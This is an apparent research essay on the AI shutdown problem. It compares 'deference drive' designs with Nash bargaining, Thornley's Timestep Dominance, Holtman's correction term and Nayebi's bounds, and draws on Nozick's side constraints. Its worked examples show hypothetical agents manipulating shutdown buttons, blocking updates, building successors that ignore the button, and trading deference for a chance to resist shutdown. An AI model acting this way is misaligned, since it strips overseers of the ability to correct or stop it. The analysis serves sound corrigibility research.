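Economists exclude this case by definition. In Osborne's slides, the definition of a bargaining problem requires that some agreement be better for both parties than disagreement. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, likewise considers only problems with "some possibility of mutual benefit". Roth's main result is that we can replace one of Nash's conditions, that no other agreement be better for both parties, with the requirement that both parties gain. A deference drive already at its maximum can't gain from any agreement, so a theory of how to divide the gains from a bargain doesn't apply to it.

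Giving the drives unequal bargaining power doesn't help. The generalised version of Nash's solution raises each party's gain to an exponent that reflects its bargaining power, but a gain of zero stays zero under any positive exponent.

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* runs into a different difficulty because it uses a shutdown subagent, which can gain from trade. Its agent maximises the product of a work utility and a shutdown utility, both between 0 and 1. If the agent keeps running after someone presses the shutdown button, the shutdown utility is 0, so the product is 0 however much work gets done. The agent therefore reliably shuts down after a press.

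The agent still has reason to interfere with the button. Suppose it expects a product of 0.2 if someone presses the button and 0.8 if nobody does, and each is equally likely. Its expected score is 0.5. If it can cut the chance of a press to 10% by lowering both values by 0.1, its expected score rises to 0.64, so it has reason to prevent the press. If the two values were swapped, it would have reason to cause one. The shutdown subagent doesn't prevent this, because its utility depends on whether the agent shuts down after a press, not on how the press came about. A drive that scored any tampering to prevent a press as 0 would protect against such tampering, because the whole product would then be 0. This protection depends on how well the drive defines resistance, and it doesn't cover an agent that causes its own shutdown.

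### Deference first, tasks second

The drives can still agree to give deference lexical priority, a complete ranking that leaves the deference drive no worse off. Plans with less expected resistance rank higher, and task value only breaks exact ties. If there are several task drives, they can bargain among themselves over how to measure task value. The deference drive then acts as a constraint on their bargain, so its zero gain is no longer a factor in Nash's formula.

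In the cleaning example, the agent accepts correction in A and B, cleaning one room in A and two in B. In C, it resists correction and cleans five. The new ranking puts B first, A second and C last. It removes the preferential gaps, and the agent still accepts correction.

If the agent starts in A, the cleaning drive loses nothing when the agent adopts this ranking, because the deference drive would have vetoed C anyway and the agent can still move to B. If the agent started in C, the cleaning drive would veto the ranking. This solution therefore leaves no drive worse off only when the default contains no resistance.

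The ranking is complete because any two plans either differ in resistance, differ only in task value, or tie on both. So an agent can complete its preferences and still defer to correction. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that using incomplete preferences to make an agent safe to shut down requires some way around their argument. Someone could accept every step of that argument and still build an agent that accepts correction, because an agent with this ranking doesn't rely on incomplete preferences. Its preferences aren't strongly incomplete, so their contract has nothing to improve. With a finite number of outcomes, we can give each one a score, such as 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C.

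Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice of a complete ranking to bargaining. When the default involves no resistance, the drive's veto rules out every ranking that would lead the agent to resist.

### What the ranking costs

The scores 3, 2 and 1 work for choices between certain outcomes but fail for gambles. Expected utility theory assumes continuity, which means roughly that if you prefer B to A and A to C, you value some gamble between B and C exactly as much as getting A for certain. You should prefer the gamble if it is almost certain to give you B, and prefer A if the gamble is almost certain to give you C, so at some probability in between you should value the two equally.

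An agent that puts deference first has no such point. If the gamble includes any chance of C, it involves some expected resistance, so the agent prefers A. If there is no chance of C, the gamble is just B, which the agent prefers to A. Because the preference switches abruptly, no single real-valued score can represent how this agent chooses between gambles. This matters most when every available plan carries some small chance of resistance.

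An agent that violates continuity can still choose coherently, though the expected value of a single score can't represent its preferences. In lexicographic expected utility theory, which goes back to Hausner's work in 1954, each outcome has a list of scores. The agent compares options by the expected value of the first score and moves on to the next only if there is a tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends this theory to agents that make a sequence of decisions and receive rewards along the way, which is closer to how people train AI systems.

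A designer might prefer to keep the single score and add a large bonus for obeying shutdown instructions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains that this is difficult because the bonus has to exceed the most that the agent could gain on its tasks by disobeying. Suppose tasks are worth up to 10 units each and the bonus is 100. With 11 tasks left, the agent could gain 110 by disobeying, so it disobeys. A bonus of 1,000 fails at 101 tasks. If the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always enough.

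An infinite bonus fails for a different reason. Infinity plus 1 is no larger than infinity plus 0, so every plan that obeys gets the same score, and the agent has no reason to do its job well. The paper solves this by keeping obedience and task value as two separate scores, as in the ranking above, except that its first score also penalises the agent for shutting itself down unasked. A deference drive would not penalise this, because shutting down unasked isn't resistance.

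A finite bonus for deference can work if task rewards have a firm upper limit. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an agent five scores: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, caution about irreversible effects, and a task reward that can't exceed some bound B. The deference score is +1 if the agent waits for human approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. The scores are combined in a weighted sum with finite weights, though Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. Deference takes priority because its weight is large enough to outweigh the other scores, given the bound on the task reward.

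For a single decision, the main condition is that the weight on deference exceed the sum of the weight on truthfulness, half the weight on caution, and B times the weight on the task, where B is the largest possible task reward. Suppose the weights are 43 for deference, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for caution and 1 for the task, and B is 10. The condition holds, because 43 is more than 22 + 10.5 + 10 = 42.5. If the task reward could reach 11, the sum would be 43.5 and the condition would fail. An agent like this would give up deference for a large enough task reward, so its deference is safe only as long as no task offers one.

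Nayebi also proves a result for agents that make many decisions, but its conditions are very restrictive. The theorem discounts rewards by a factor γ for every step into the future and requires each safety margin, including the one for caution, to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. The margin for caution is always smaller than the weight on caution, which is the smallest of the four safety weights, so M is more than four times that weight. It follows that γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, so γ must be less than 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. This is the problem of the growing bonus in another form, because later rewards add up and a finite weight has to outweigh all of them.

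Keeping the scores separate avoids this problem, but someone still has to give the agent the ranking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* warns that if the agent learns it from examples of human choices that don't record whether the person had asked for shutdown, it learns whichever preference is more common. It may then always favour shutting down or always favour continuing, whatever anyone asks. The paper suggests building in the priority on shutdown instructions by hand and learning only the task values from data.

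Nobody has shown how to do this in a large language model, and Nayebi says his framework is not a ready-made solution for current models. The paper on non-Archimedean utilities also proposes that instructions in a system prompt, where developers set a model's general rules, should take strict priority over instructions from users. But it reports that most models in the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

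## What an indifferent drive lets through

If a deference drive already has all it wants, the task drives can't offer it anything in exchange for its consent. But they may not need to, because it may consent without getting anything in return.

### Consent without payment

Suppose an agent resists nothing by default, so the deference drive's utility D is zero. Cleaning a second room leaves D at zero, and so does any other plan in which the agent doesn't block, evade or undo a correction.

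If the drive objects to every plan that doesn't benefit it, it vetoes cleaning the second room and everything else, like the shutdown subagent that was satisfied by doing nothing. If it objects only to plans that make it worse off, the robot can clean, but the task drives can also pursue any other plan that leaves D at zero. If the drive counts only the agent's own resistance, one of those plans might be to build a machine that ignores the people in charge of it.

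Changing the rule for ties can't fix this if the new rule depends only on D. Cleaning a room and building the machine have the same D, so any such rule treats them alike. Tossing a coin, for example, would block half the plans of each kind. To distinguish them, the drive needs either a broader definition of resistance, which lowers D for some plans, or another concern, which gives the task drives something to trade with.

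Wentworth and Lorell's bid/ask spread, a minimum gain that each drive requires, doesn't help either. It blocks all work if the default contains no resistance, and it protects little otherwise. Suppose the agent resists 30 corrections by default and the deference drive requires a gain of 0.1. A task drive can meet this requirement by offering a 10% chance of complying with one more correction. That offer is enough to get the deference drive to accept any number of changes that it doesn't count as resistance, whether they are trivial or disastrous.

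A spread can also make a drive seem less willing to switch than it is. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* notes that an agent that won't spend resources to change the button's state may have a preferential gap, or it may be indifferent and have a spread. An improvement larger than the spread would distinguish the two cases, because only the indifferent agent would then switch.

### Twelve presses caused and twelve prevented

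A drive could easily miss a trade in which an agent causes some presses of its shutdown button and prevents an equal number of others. Petersen calls this trammelling. The same post gives no figures for it, but the numbers from the pizza contract can illustrate it.

| How the run ends | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unpressed, low value | 40 | 28 |
| Pressed | 30 | 30 |
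| Unpressed, high value | 30 | 42 |

The agent causes a button press in 12 runs that would have had low value, and prevents one in 12 runs that then have high value. It manipulates the button 24 times, but people who checked only how often it shut down would see no change.

Whether a drive objects depends on what it counts.

| What the drive counts | Without manipulation | With manipulation | Does it object? |
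|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that end in a press | 30 | 30 | No |
| Presses prevented | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Presses caused or prevented | 0 | 24 | Yes |

Wentworth suspects that causality is the key, and that we want an agent that doesn't cause the button to switch between pressed and unpressed, even when the frequency of each state stays the same. A drive that depends only on those frequencies can't give us such an agent.

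A deference drive belongs in the second row, since preventing a press is resistance but causing one isn't. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem likewise forbids an agent to prevent shutdown requests but lets it cause them, because encouraging shutdown may be good if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

Objecting to the prevented presses is enough to stop this trade. If the agent only caused presses, it would end up with 28 low-value runs, 42 presses and 30 high-value runs. It doesn't prefer that to the original mix, so it has no reason to cause them. But if some task drive did gain from shutdown, the deference drive would let the agent press its own button, and people would lose runs they wanted to continue.

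### Timestep Dominance

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley tries to prevent manipulation without a deference drive. He proposes training agents to follow the Timestep Dominance Principle, under which they compare plans separately for each possible shutdown time. One plan timestep-dominates another if it gives at least as much expected utility for every possible shutdown time, and more for at least one. The agent must prefer the dominating plan.

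In his example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it.

| | Leave | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown at step 2 | 90% | 10% |
| Total utility if shutdown comes at step 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of shutdown at step 3 | 10% | 90% |
| Total utility if shutdown comes at step 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Expected total utility | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected total utility blocks the button, but one that follows Thornley's principle leaves it alone, because not blocking it is better by one unit no matter when shutdown comes. An agent following the principle gives no weight to the fact that blocking makes late shutdown more likely.

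Thornley's main hypothesis is that all resistance has this form, because resisting always uses up resources that the agent could have spent on its goals. The principle doesn't make the agent short-sighted, because it doesn't apply to investments that do worse if shutdown comes early and better if it comes late.

In his comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley used this to argue that trammelling wouldn't overturn the agent's strict preference for leaving the button alone. To reverse that preference, the agent would first have to choose between parts of the two gambles, such as certain shutdown at step 2 and certain shutdown at step 3. It would then have to treat as possible something it had earlier given zero probability, which he doesn't expect competent agents to do.

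This works if the agent makes each choice separately. Once it knows it is in a low-value run, giving something up to cause a press makes it worse off no matter when shutdown comes. The same is true of giving something up to prevent a press in a run that could have high value.

But the agent in the post commits to a policy before it knows which kind of run it is in. Suppose low-value runs are worth 1, high-value runs are worth 3, each manipulation reduces a run's value by 0.1, and all presses come at the same time. The policy raises the average value of unpressed runs from about 1.86 to about 2.18, because more of them are high-value. It lowers the average value of pressed runs by 0.04. Neither policy dominates the other, so the principle doesn't rule out manipulation.

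The agent then needs some other rule to choose a plan. One candidate Thornley mentions is to maximise expected total utility among the plans that aren't dominated. If a pressed run is worth 1, the total over 100 runs is 160 without manipulation and 181.6 with it, so under this rule the agent manipulates the button.

A commenter on the post made the same objection in general terms, arguing that even if manipulation always has a downside, the proposal allows the agent not to trammel but doesn't forbid trammelling. The commenter also doubted that a gap could be strong enough, since someone with no preference between A and B would almost certainly accept a dollar less if B happened in return for a billion dollars more if A happened.

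In a closely related problem that Thornley lists as unsolved, agents may "manage the news" by arranging for people to press the button only when things go badly. His principle doesn't require an agent to do this if it uses up resources, and he hopes that further principles will prevent it. He also suggests that the agent would keep its preferential gaps, because closing them has a drawback and no benefit for any given time of shutdown. The policy above is a counterexample, since it does better whenever nobody presses the button.

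The hypothesis that resistance always has a downside for the agent is also open to doubt. The same commenter pointed out that controlling the button might have no net downside, or might use only resources that wouldn't matter until after the first possible shutdown. Thornley answers that people can make sure interference always has some downside for the agent, so his proposal depends partly on how people build the button and its surroundings.

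### Recklessness

Thornley accepts that his agents will be reckless. Suppose an agent can make money by working or by stealing. Working earns $1 at the first step and carries a 1% chance of shutdown at step 2. Stealing earns $2 and carries a 99% chance. If the agent survives step 2, it earns $1 at every later step until shutdown at step 100. Working earns $98.02 on average and stealing earns $2.98, but the principle favours stealing, because stealing earns a dollar more than working for any given shutdown time.

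He argues that any agent people can shut down must be reckless in this way. Suppose people are about to shut the agent down, and it can either focus on its job or disable its shutdown button. If focusing has the same payoff as stealing did, and disabling has the same payoff as working did, an agent that looks only at payoffs must treat this choice like the one between stealing and working. If it works instead of stealing, it also disables the button.

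A deference drive can avoid this because it doesn't depend only on payoffs. The task drive prefers working over stealing, and disabling over focusing. The deference drive vetoes disabling because it is resistance, but allows working, so the agent works honestly and lets people shut it down.

This is a real advantage, but it depends on the drive recognising every form of resistance. Thornley warns that training might produce a less complete aversion, such as one to only the kinds of interference that came up in training.

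### Corrections that nobody issues

The honest worker avoids shutdown by giving nobody a reason to shut it down, which is what people want. But an agent can reduce the number of corrections in other ways, and a deference drive that counts resisted corrections doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose people would normally issue ten corrections. D is zero whether the agent complies with all ten or arranges things so that nobody issues any. The task drive does better without the interruptions and the deference drive does no worse, so the change is a weak improvement and the deference drive doesn't block it.

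It can be hard to tell whether a change like this is resistance. One commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagined an AI that makes money for its owner and persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. This could be legitimate work or a bribe to keep the owner from pressing the shutdown button.

Another commenter suggested that, with good enough tools, we could look inside the AI to see whether it counted the lower chance of a press as an advantage. The reply was that motives can be hard to judge even with such tools. For example, a revolutionary may sincerely want only to overthrow an unjust hierarchy and still end up in power, because evolution favoured behaviour that tends to gain power.

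Thornley gives an example with no such motive. An agent builds a lemonade stand in the best place to sell lemonade, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. He defines resistance as trying to prevent a press, so this doesn't count as resistance. He is optimistic about such cases because the agent isn't working against anyone, and people can probably arrange things so that its ordinary work doesn't interfere with shutdown.

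A deference drive that counts only attempts to resist correction would allow the stand, while one that counts every effect on the number of corrections would block it. But the second drive would also count against good work, because satisfied people make fewer corrections. To avoid both problems, the drive has to consider why people are correcting the agent less, which requires some view of what they would want if they understood what it was doing.

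### When the agent can change the odds

A shutdown subagent can also be indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. It then doesn't object to the interference that *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* describes, where the agent changes the chance of a press to raise the expected product of its work and shutdown scores. Suppose the shutdown score is 1 whenever the agent obeys, including when nobody asks it to stop, and the work score is 0.2 if someone presses the button and 0.45 if nobody does.

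| | No interference | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a press | 50% | 10% |
| Product if pressed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product if not pressed | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Expected product | 0.325 | 0.38 |

Interference raises the expected product, and the shutdown score is 1 in every case, so the shutdown subagent has no reason to object.

A designer could remove the motive by lowering the shutdown score for unpressed runs to 4/9, which would make both products 0.2. But if the agent then found a way to raise its unpressed work score to 0.5, the product for unpressed runs would rise to about 0.22, and the agent would again have a reason to prevent a press. According to the post, the agent has no motive to interfere only when the two products are exactly equal, which will rarely happen unless someone designs the scores that way.

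Wentworth replied that the post omits the most important part of his and Lorell's proposal, which is that each subagent plans as though nothing could influence the button. Under that assumption, interference only lowers the work subagent's score from 0.45 to 0.40, so the subagent has no reason to interfere.

This answers the example, and the post says that it isn't meant as a refutation. But the same belief would also lead the shutdown subagent to let the agent remove the button.

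### Holtman's correction term

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) adds a correction term that compensates an agent when people press a button, so that the agent is indifferent to the press. The simulated agent runs a car factory and, before the press, gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the press, each petrol car is worth −2. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without the correction term, it lobbies for delay whenever it has any power to do so.

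Adjusting the rewards by hand can stop the lobbying, but only if they balance exactly. In one set of simulations, the agent didn't lobby when electric cars were worth 2 points after a press. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

When someone presses the button, Holtman's correction term gives the agent the value it could have expected under its old goal, minus the value it can now expect under its new one. If these are 150 and 80, the agent gets 70. Its total is then 150, as if nobody had pressed the button. With this term, the agent didn't lobby at any level of lobbying power he reports.

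But the agent is merely indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so small incentives can still sway it. Holtman let the agent press the button itself or disable it. The agent did neither when either action would cut production by 1% in that step, was indifferent when production was unaffected, and took one or the other when either would raise production by 1%. Like Thornley, Holtman therefore relies on making the agent worse off if it interferes.

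The agent will also delete the correction term itself if offered enough. In another simulation, a visitor offers it extra petrol cars to do this. It refuses four cars but accepts six, and then goes back to lobbying. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. He warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote many resources to protecting its reward function, and would make it easier to blackmail. A deference drive with nothing to gain would refuse any such offer, provided that it counts deleting a safeguard as resistance.

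### Successors

Holtman also let the agent build a second assembly line, run by a new agent that would either obey or ignore orders to stop. Both kinds of new agent cost the same, and the original agent was indifferent between them. Until someone presses the button, it plans more or less as though nobody ever will, so it places no value on being able to stop the second line.

Holtman fixed this by adding a penalty that applies if the agent could no longer achieve a minimum score under its new goal. That worked for a second line that builds petrol cars, but it wouldn't work for one that builds only petrol engines, because the new goal penalises only finished cars. For such cases, he relies on the agent wanting successors it can redirect, since its own plans may change. He claims that, with this assumption, his design meets all five conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible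 agent, including the one on successors. He also attributes part of their pessimism to their model, in which nothing in the world can alter the agent's goal.

A stronger objection, from a critic in an online discussion, is that the agent with only the correction term isn't indifferent at all. If its only choice is which successor to create, it will prefer one that ignores the button. We can check this with Holtman's rewards, ignoring discounting. Suppose someone presses the button as soon as the successor exists, and the successor then builds ten cars in each of five steps.

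| What the successor builds in each step | Value under the old goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 electric cars | 50 | 50 |
| 10 petrol cars | 100 | −100 |
| 9 electric cars and 1 petrol car | 55 | 35 |

The critic is right about this case. The correction term makes the agent's total equal to the value under the old goal, so the agent gets 100 for a successor that ignores the button press and 50 for one that obeys. Holtman's agent was indifferent because its successors took orders from it and it expected never to tell them to stop, whereas the critic's successors respond to the button directly.

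The critic was less sure about the version with the extra penalty. In this example, the penalty rules out the successor that builds only petrol cars, because its value under the new goal is below Holtman's minimum of 5. But the agent still prefers the successor that builds one petrol car in ten to the one that fully obeys.

A deference drive that counts only its own agent's resistance would allow any of these successors. It could count the successors' resistance too, but it would then need a definition of a successor. Stuart Armstrong has argued that there may be no clear line between building a successor and making any other choice that limits what the agent can do later. His example is an agent that makes paperclips and may later receive the goal of making staples instead. It could buy shares in a paperclip company that it can never sell, or it could hand its investments to a subagent that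 cares only about paperclips. The result is the same, but a rule about successors would cover only the subagent.

Nayebi also criticises indifference methods for failing to ensure that successors inherit an agent's corrigibility. His own guarantee covers agents that create other agents and discount future rewards. It limits the chance that they violate a safety condition, provided the errors in their learning and planning are limited. Thornley expects that creating only corrigible subagents would have to be trained as a separate goal, with the usual difficulties. He thinks it would be easier to train this goal into his agents than into agents that maximise money. Both kinds of agent would see a drawback in the new goal, but his wouldn't also mind that it made early shutdown more likely.

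### After the correction

An agent can also accept a correction that its own actions have made worthless. In another of Armstrong's examples, people are almost certain to change the paperclip agent's goal to making staples. Before they do, it can choose among these options.

| Option | Value for paperclips | Value for staples |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| Stay flexible | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
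| Gain slightly more for paperclips and destroy most of the world | 101 | −1,000,000 |

An agent that doesn't care what follows its correction chooses to destroy most of the world, because that is worth one more unit under its current goal. It then accepts its new goal without resistance. D is zero for all three options, so a deference drive gives the agent no reason to choose differently.

Adding a preference for flexibility wouldn't be enough, because Armstrong describes an equally destructive option that keeps some choices open. He concludes that the agent must already care, at least a little, about any goal people might later give it. He warns that the boundaries of his model are unclear, but the example needs only an agent that prefers 101 to 100. A drive that values only non-resistance can't supply concern for those later goals, so it would have to come from another drive, or from a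 deference drive that also values something else.

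## Whether the drive cares about each act or about total resistance

The proof that a satisfied deference drive has nothing to gain assumed that the drive's utility is D = −E[R], where R is the agent's total resistance over its lifetime. This drive is total-based because it values having as little resistance as possible overall, regardless of when it happens. But a drive that "values only non-resistance" could also be act-based, meaning that it values not resisting the current correction and gives later acts no weight.

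If the agent never resists correction, the two drives produce the same behavior. They differ when the agent expects to resist later and could act now to reduce that resistance.

### One resistance today against five later

Suppose an agent's operators order it to install an update. The agent predicts that the update will weaken its deference drive and lead it to resist five later corrections. If it blocks the update, which is itself an act of resistance, it expects to resist only two later corrections.

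| | Install the update | Block the update |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance today | 0 | 1 |
| Expected resistance later | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |

The total-based drive already wants the update blocked, since three is less than five, so the task drives don't have to offer it anything. The act-based drive considers only the first row and refuses to block it.

The example works only if something weakens the act-based drive. If that drive kept its full veto, it would block each later act of resistance, and the agent would resist only where its default already included resistance.

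The total-based drive's choice is a bad sign for designers, because retraining is one of the corrections they want the agent to accept. Suppose the drive has a faulty definition of resistance that retraining would fix. The drive counts future resistance by its current definition, so it may count the corrected agent as more resistant, which would give it a reason to protect the faulty definition.

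The agent doesn't need to be confident in its forecast to block the update. Blocking takes one act of resistance today, and it prevents three later acts if the forecast is right and none if the update would make no difference. An agent with the total-based drive therefore blocks whenever it thinks the forecast has more than a one in three chance of being right. At 40%, blocking prevents an expected 1.2 later acts, which is more than the one act it takes, so the agent blocks an update that it thinks is probably harmless.

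### Side constraints and a "utilitarianism of rights"

Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar choice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes two ways a moral theory can take rights seriously. It can aim to minimize violations of rights, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights", or it can treat rights as side constraints, which rule out certain acts whatever the goal.

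His example is a mob, enraged by a crime, that is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Someone could calm the mob by knowingly punishing an innocent person. A utilitarianism of rights requires this because it would violate one person's rights but prevent many worse violations, while a side constraint forbids it.

An act-based drive with a veto works like a side constraint. It rules out acts of resistance, and the task drives choose among the remaining acts. The total-based drive is closer to what Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights", though that view counts everyone's violations and the drive counts only its own agent's resistance.

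Hammerton (2016) draws two distinctions in *Patient-Relativity in Morality* that make the comparison more precise. An agent-neutral rule gives everyone the same aim, such as minimizing killing overall, while an agent-relative rule gives each person their own aim, such as not killing anyone themselves. A moment-neutral rule treats all of a person's acts alike whenever they happen, while a moment-relative rule gives priority to what the person is about to do. The total-based and act-based drives are both agent-relative, but the total-based drive is moment-neutral and the act-based drive is moment-relative. A drive that counted every machine's resistance would be neutral in both ways, and it would lead its agent to block one correction to stop two other machines from blocking one each.

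Nozick himself asks why, if it matters so much that nobody violates a side constraint, the goal shouldn't be to minimize violations. It seems odd to forbid an act for being of a certain kind when it would prevent several more of that kind. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, after the theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results.

Nozick replies that people are not tools for other people's ends. Someone may accept a painful visit to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. A society has no life of its own in which one person's gain could make up for another's loss, so sacrificing one person simply uses that person for the benefit of others.

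*Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) finds that Nozick never gives this view a sustained justification, and tries to supply one. It starts from each person's prerogative not to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome, and argues that others may not suppress her use of that prerogative, even for the overall good. The argument applies fairly well to correction: if operators have the prerogative to decide when to correct an agent, the agent may not override one of their decisions to protect more of their decisions later.

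Another common reply is that constraints are agent-relative. Each person is required not to kill, rather than to minimise killing overall. This explains why you may not kill one person to stop someone else from killing five, but it doesn't settle whether you may kill one to stop yourself from killing five later.

Hammerton describes such a case. Homicidal desires are slowly taking over Alfred's mind, and he correctly judges that he will kill several people later unless he kills one now. This case has the same structure as the update example, including a change in Alfred that explains why he would later do what he now rejects.

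Philosophers disagree about what someone in this position should do. Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues that we have a duty to violate some rights now if that is the only way to avoid violating a larger number of at least equally stringent rights later. He derives this duty from widely accepted requirements that our choices be consistent. The total-based drive likewise accepts some resistance now to prevent more later. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, rejects the view that people may minimise their own violations, and defends constraints that are relative to both the agent and the time. The act-based drive fits his view. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, also denies that we may minimise our own violations, but bases this on the relation between an agent and the people she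 would wrong.

### When the same people issue every correction

One of Hammerton's examples bears on which drive a designer should choose, though the designer doesn't need to settle what morality requires. Alfred has promised his colleague Marvin a report by tonight and has promised work to five other colleagues by tomorrow. He can keep either his promise to Marvin or his promises to the other five. Some people who accept a constraint against breaking promises think he should keep the five, and others think that would be using Marvin to benefit the rest.

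Now suppose that Alfred made all six promises to Marvin. Hammerton expects many people to change their minds, because Marvin would rather have five promises kept than one. Marvin also can't complain that Alfred has neglected him for someone else's benefit.

An agent's corrections may all come from the same operators too. Nozick's point about separate persons then gives little support to an act-based drive, since the operators harmed by today's resistance would also benefit when the agent obeys more of their later corrections. On this point, the ethics supports the total-based drive.

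But Alfred could also ask Marvin which promises matter most to him. Similarly, the agent could tell its operators what it expects the update to do. If they believe it, they can cancel the update. Expected resistance then falls to two, with none today, which is better than either option in the table. If they don't believe it, they have decided that the agent is mistaken. Corrections exist partly so that people can make that decision, and a drive that cares about total resistance overrides it based on the forecast they rejected.

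### A stake in every task

The total-based drive also has preferences about ordinary work, because almost anything an agent does could slightly change the chance that it resists later. The drive doesn't care whether the kitchen is clean, but it cares whether cleaning it makes later resistance more likely.

Suppose a household robot has a 0.1% chance of resisting any given correction, perhaps because it misjudges an instruction and carries on. It will receive 240 corrections if it spends the year cleaning the kitchen, where people often interrupt it, but only 24 if it cleans the attic. The expected number of times it resists is 0.24 in the kitchen and 0.024 in the attic, so the total-based drive prefers the attic.

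The cleaning drive can use this. Suppose it values a clean kitchen at 10 units, a clean attic at 6, and blocking a shutdown planned for the end of the year at 50. By default, the robot cleans the kitchen. The cleaning drive offers to have it clean the attic instead, in return for a 20% chance of blocking the shutdown.

| | Expected resistance | Value to the cleaning drive |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (default) | 0.24 | 10 |
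| Attic | 0.024 | 6 |
| Attic, with a 20% chance of blocking the shutdown | about 0.224 | 16 |

The deference drive would most like the robot to clean the attic and block nothing, but the cleaning drive vetoes that. Both drives gain from the contract, so the robot moves to the attic and now has a one in five chance of resisting shutdown.

Task drives can offer a total-based drive more than task outcomes, contrary to the reply's third premise. They can offer to do a different task, do the same task somewhere else, or do it when fewer people are around. All of these affect expected resistance, so the total-based drive can gain from them even if it doesn't value the work itself.

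The no-gain proof is still valid if the probability of resistance under the default is exactly zero, but an agent that allows for its own mistakes will rarely assign a probability of zero.

A drive that values low total resistance also gains when people issue fewer corrections, since each correction is another chance to resist. If it expects some resistance, it therefore has a reason to favour manipulation that reduces corrections, as long as it doesn't count that manipulation as resistance. A drive that is already satisfied has no such reason, but it wouldn't oppose the manipulation either.

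### Lexical priority when nothing is certain

Lexical priority was supposed to prevent these trades, but it lets the task drives affect the choice only between plans with exactly the same expected resistance. When every plan carries some small chance of resistance, exact ties become rare, so the task drives hardly ever matter.

Suppose one plan cleans every room in the house with an expected resistance of 0.010000, and another cleans nothing with 0.009999. The agent chooses to clean nothing, to avoid an extra one in a million chance of resisting a correction. It would make the same choice even if the first plan also cured a disease. Its best option might be to switch itself off for good, because an agent that isn't running can't resist anything, and a deference drive doesn't count shutting down unasked as resistance.

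Nozick similarly notes that we don't rank the non-violation of our own rights above everything else, since we would rather live in a desirable society where people sometimes violate them than survive alone on a desert island. An agent that gives lexical priority to a total-based drive would choose the island.

Thorstad calls performance given up for the sake of safety a safety tax. His example is an agent trained to have no preference between a short game and a long one. In a small grid world, it can press a button to get three more steps and collect a second coin. The agent chooses between the two games at random, even if the long one offers far more coins, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. A total-based drive with lexical priority also has no upper limit on its safety tax, and the tax applies whenever two plans differ at all in expected resistance.

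One remedy is for the agent to ignore small differences. For example, it could treat two plans as tied on deference if their expected resistance differs by less than 0.01, and then choose the one that cleans more rooms.

| Plan | Expected resistance | Rooms cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.008 | 2 |
| C | 0.016 | 3 |

The agent prefers B to A and C to B, because each pair is tied on deference. But A and C differ by 0.016 on deference, so it prefers A to C. These preferences form a cycle, and Petersen's proof that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

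Fixed bands avoid the cycle. If one band runs from 0 up to 0.01 and the next from 0.01 up to 0.02, the agent ranks B first, A second and C third. But a trivial difference across the edge of a band then outweighs any amount of work. Within a band, the task drives can use the whole allowance on whichever correction matters most to them, so even the strictest band allows a plan with a 0.9% chance of blocking shutdown.

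Nozick considers another way of turning a constraint into a goal, by giving infinite negative weight to one's own violations. He dismisses this as gimmicky. Under uncertainty, it also fails for the same reason as an infinite bonus for obedience, because every plan with some chance of a violation gets the same score.

The act-based drive has a smaller version of the same problem. It has to decide only whether the act at hand is resistance, not forecast a lifetime of resistance, but the agent may not be sure about even one act. Suppose the robot hears what might be a muffled "stop" through a door. If the drive objects to any chance of resistance, the robot can hardly do anything in a noisy house. If it objects only when the chance is at least 1%, the robot can take a hundred independent risks of 0.9% each, which gives it about a 60% chance of resisting at least once. A task drive could also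 split one risky act into several steps that each fall below the threshold.

Still, the act-based drive leaves the robot far more freedom to work. Most of what a robot does in a kitchen isn't plausibly resistance to anything, so the act-based drive has no preference about it and the cleaning drive can decide.

### What the act-based drive gives away

The act-based drive will not consent to resistance now in exchange for any promise of future deference, and the reply depends on this refusal. If a task drive offers to comply with the next hundred corrections if it can resist this one, the act-based drive gives those hundred corrections no weight and refuses.

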